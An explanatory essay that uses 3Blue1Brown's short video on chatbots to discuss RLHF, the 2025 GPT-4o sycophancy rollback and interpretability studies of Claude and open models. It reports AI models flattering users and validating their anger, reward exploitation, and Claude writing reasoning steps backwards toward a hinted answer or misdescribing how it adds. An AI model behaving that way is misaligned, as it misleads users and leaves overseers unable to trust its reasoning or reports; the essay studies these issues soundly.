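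The channel's website places the second part directly after Chapter 7, so the series now covers one of the three topics that Sanderson and Sun put off. By mid-November 2026 there was no sign of the third part or of a lesson on RLHF. The newest video on 3Blue1Brown's home page was a 16 October reflection on the future of mathematics. The 27 seconds in the brief video therefore appear to be the series' main discussion of human feedback so far.

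### The objection that such videos are superficial

Ludditus' blog post *How does a LLM work?* (2025) argues that all YouTube videos about how chatbots work are superficial, because popular science can't be very specific and the people who make the videos don't work in the field. It says the videos can still help to some extent, and recommends several of Sanderson's, with the brief video first.

The first reason holds for the brief video on its own, because someone who has seen only its account of attention couldn't work through the "bank" example or explain why "river" has no effect when it comes after "bank". But the reason doesn't hold for the longer chapters, which include the attention formula and enough detail to count GPT-3's parameters. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, called Chapter 6 "by far the clearest explanation I've seen of the topic anywhere" in *3Blue1Brown*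 (2024).

The second reason is weaker, because anyone can check an explanation, whatever its maker's job. Sanderson does make mistakes. In the video of Chapter 7, he showed a program that seemed to fit 10,000 vectors into 100 dimensions with every pair within one degree of a right angle. A flaw in the program had hidden some pairs that were almost parallel, though his broader point about high-dimensional spaces still holds. Sanderson and Sun explain the error in the text version and add better figures from a viewer, Nick Yoder. He calculated that GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions have room for more than 40 billion directions if the angles can be as small as 85 degrees.

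Sanderson also doesn't present the brief video as complete, since he ends it by recommending the series and the talk. That answers the charge of superficiality well for people who watch them, but it does little for a museum visitor who sees the animation once and moves on to the robot.

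## Human feedback and behaviour that nobody designed

In the video, Sanderson says that completing random text from the internet is a very different goal from being a good AI assistant. On a web forum, the text after a question about resetting a router may be an answer, a post from someone else with the same problem, or an advertisement. A model trained only on such pages gives each of these some probability. Setting the question in a script with a helpful assistant makes an answer more likely, but doesn't guarantee a good one.

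Sanderson explains the remedy, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), only briefly. Workers "flag unhelpful or problematic predictions", and their corrections change the parameters so that the model favours predictions users prefer. His explanation gets the purpose right but leaves out a second model, which turns a limited number of human judgements into scores for any answer.

### How people's judgements change a model

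Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the method that became standard. They worked at OpenAI and turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors:

1. Contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to predict them token by token. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
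2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst.
3. The team trained a reward model to give each answer a score that fits these rankings.
4. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons between two answers, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The reward model's loss for one comparison is

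loss = −ln σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here r₁ is the reward of the answer the contractor preferred, and r₂ is the reward of the other. The function σ turns the difference r₁ − r₂ into a probability. If two answers have rewards of 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8, which implies a 69% chance that a person prefers the first. The loss is 0.37 if the contractor did prefer it and 1.17 if not. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same result.

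The reward model makes mistakes, and a language model trained only to maximise its score could learn to exploit them. To limit this, the team subtracted a penalty for drifting from the model that had learned from the example answers:

adjusted reward = r − β · ln(p_new / p_start)

The new model and the starting model each give the same answer a probability, and these are the two probabilities in the formula. β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, a value chosen here for illustration, the penalty for an answer that has become ten times as likely is 0.23, which would lower a reward of 1.2 to 0.97.

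Sanderson's wording suggests that workers correct the chatbot's predictions directly. For InstructGPT, workers mostly compared whole answers, and in the last step the reward model scored new answers without human input.

The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. When GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions, the figure was 71%. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

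People who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as the contractors who had, so the result didn't depend on asking the people who trained it. But the training contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues say their method fits a model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to "human values" in general.

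The exhibit covers the workers in more detail than the video does. The Computer History Museum writes that millions of people, many of them in developing countries and some in European prisons, label data for AI. They are often underpaid and may spend 12 hours a day clicking on images or words. David Brock, the exhibit's lead curator, says in the museum's *Behind the Scenes* that much of this labour can be exploitative or even harmful. He also mentions Karya, a nonprofit that tries to use AI work to reduce poverty in India. The museum is describing many kinds of data work, so its text isn't evidence of what InstructGPT's contractors earned.

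### Feedback without a human judge

As of late 2026, human comparisons are only one source of rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several criteria for the company's rewards, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules for its models, and whether users like it. The example answers can also come from existing models.

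Another model can also do the ranking. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution, a long document about the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models. According to *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude uses the document to write training conversations, produce answers that fit those values, and rank possible answers. Anthropic can then train later versions of Claude on this material. People still write the principles, but nobody has to compare each pair of answers. However, errors in the ranking model's judgement may pass to its successor.

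For some tasks, a program can check the result. If a maths problem has a known answer, the program can give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It can test computer code by running it. Flattery doesn't increase the reward in these cases. However, a program can't check a letter of condolence this way, and a correct final answer doesn't prove that the steps before it were sound.

Checkable rewards suit models that write out their reasoning at length before they answer. OpenAI released its first such model only two months before the brief video, so Sanderson could hardly have treated such models as typical. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that long reasoning often improves Claude's answers but can be misleading. When given a hint about the answer to a hard problem, Claude sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that led to the suggested answer.

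Many chatbots can also use tools, such as a web search or a calculator. The model writes the request, and the software carries it out. The brief video gives viewers no reason to expect either the hidden pages of reasoning or the search.

### The flattering update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and had to start withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the update as "overly flattering or agreeable". The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

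The update had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company didn't trace the problem to a single change, so the button-based reward probably contributed but hasn't been shown to be the only cause.

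OpenAI's tests before release hadn't caught the problem, and none of them measured sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. It later said this was "the wrong call".

Sanderson says that human feedback makes a model more likely to give predictions that users prefer. The withdrawn update shows why that isn't always an improvement, since people may like an answer when they read it but later regret acting on it.

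### Set by training, open to study

Near the end of the video, Sanderson says that a model's specific behaviour is "an emergent phenomenon" of how training tunes its parameters. He adds that this makes it "incredibly challenging" to understand why the model makes the exact predictions it does.

Sanderson is right that nobody sets the behaviour by hand. Developers choose the network's design, the training text and the rewards, and Anthropic's constitution is an attempt to shape how its models behave. But training sets the parameters, and the GPT-4o update shows that the result can surprise the developers. Sanderson uses "emergent" broadly, for behaviour that arises from training, while some researchers reserve it for abilities that appear only in larger models.

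It may still be possible to explain the behaviour, and Sanderson doesn't say otherwise. Researchers with access to a model can record every number inside it, change some of them and run it again. But there are billions of numbers, and it is hard to find out which ones matter.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to do this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, they trained a substitute for the feed-forward layers with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features strengthened which others on the way to the output. They then tested the graph by weakening or strengthening features in the original model.

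In one experiment, Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the first word of the second line. They had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the new line ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it ended in "green", although that doesn't rhyme.

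The team repeated the test by adding "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the line ended with the added word in 70% of cases. In the carrot poem, the change had an effect only at the line break. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the earlier word "like", so the planned ending influenced the wording that led to it.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. Their substitute model is an imperfect copy, and it doesn't explain why attention picks the tokens it does. Analysing even a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work.

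### Whether other models plan their rhymes

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) points out that outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic hasn't released the model's parameters. Researchers have looked for similar planning in open models instead, with mixed results.

Under the strict definition in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), a model plans only if something inside it causes a later word and also shapes the words that lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen tested Alibaba's Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose correctly, and its features for the coming noun affected the choice. The smallest models always chose "a". In couplets, changing the rhyme features often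 changed the last word in the larger models, but the words before it didn't suit the new rhyme any better. Unlike Claude, those models prepared the rhyme but didn't write towards it.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) used small classifiers to predict the coming rhyme from a model's vectors. In Google's Gemma 3 models, the classifiers did better with the vector at the line break than with the one at the next position, and this advantage rose from 0.11 at one billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. This shows that the vectors contain information about the rhyme, but not that the model uses it. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested that more directly in models of up to 2.6 billion parameters by replacing all the numbers at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Together, these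 results fit the idea that this kind of planning develops in larger models, but they don't show that every chatbot does it.

### A result from July 2026

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports a simpler way to read some of what a model is working on. The researchers calculated how a small change in a vector inside Claude would affect the words it might write at that point or later, and averaged the effect over 1,000 texts. The resulting tool turns any such vector h into a ranked list of words:

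lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

J is the average effect on the model's final vector, "norm" rescales the result, and W converts it into a score for each token. The researchers call the patterns they find this way the J-space.

They asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the list, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Replacing a planned rhyme word changed the whole line of a poem, as in the earlier study. When they removed the J-space's most active contents, Claude still wrote fluently, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

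Nobody designed the J-space, and it exists after pretraining alone. Later training, which Sanderson covers in 27 seconds, changes its contents. For example, when a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of medication, "WARNING" appeared in the J-space while the fully trained model was still processing the message, whereas in the pretrained model it appeared only when the reply began.

The tool finds only concepts that fit in a single token. According to the full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, its readings are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the insides of language models, reproduced Anthropic's core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He writes in the *External commentary* by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) that he expects many false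 positives and isn't convinced of every detail. Sanderson's "incredibly challenging" is still fair, because researchers can now explain parts of some answers but not a whole model.

### From prediction to understanding

People sometimes argue that a chatbot only predicts the next word and therefore understands nothing. The argument needs two premises that this short version leaves out:

1. A chatbot produces its answers by predicting one token after another.
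2. A system that does this has learned only which words tend to follow which.
3. Knowing only that isn't understanding.
4. Therefore, a chatbot understands nothing.

The brief video supports the premise about prediction, though RLHF complicates it a little. The prediction loop stays the same, but after RLHF the model's probabilities favour answers that earn high rewards and no longer estimate how a random web page would continue.

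The premise about what the system has learned is much weaker, because a system's task is different from the method it uses to do it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found that features for Texas were active as it worked out the answer, "Austin". Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". The researchers also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so word association was only part of the process.

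Whether any of this counts as understanding depends on the definition. One test is whether a system can use the same piece of information in different ways. When Anthropic replaced "France" with "China" inside Claude, Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency all changed to match. If understanding requires conscious experience, these experiments don't settle the question, and Anthropic says they don't show whether Claude can feel anything.

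However, Claude doesn't necessarily understand everything it writes about. It adds 36 and 59 by estimating the total along one path and working out the last digit along another, but when asked how it got 95, it describes carrying the one, as schoolchildren do. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition from people's writing and learned to do it separately.

Sanderson doesn't argue that prediction rules out understanding. The Computer History Museum asks visitors in a heading, "It talks, but does it understand?" It cites a 2023 Microsoft paper that found signs of real intelligence in large language models for "yes", and the 2021 paper that compared them to parrots for "no". The museum leaves that question open, but its introduction states as fact that chatbots "aren't conscious".
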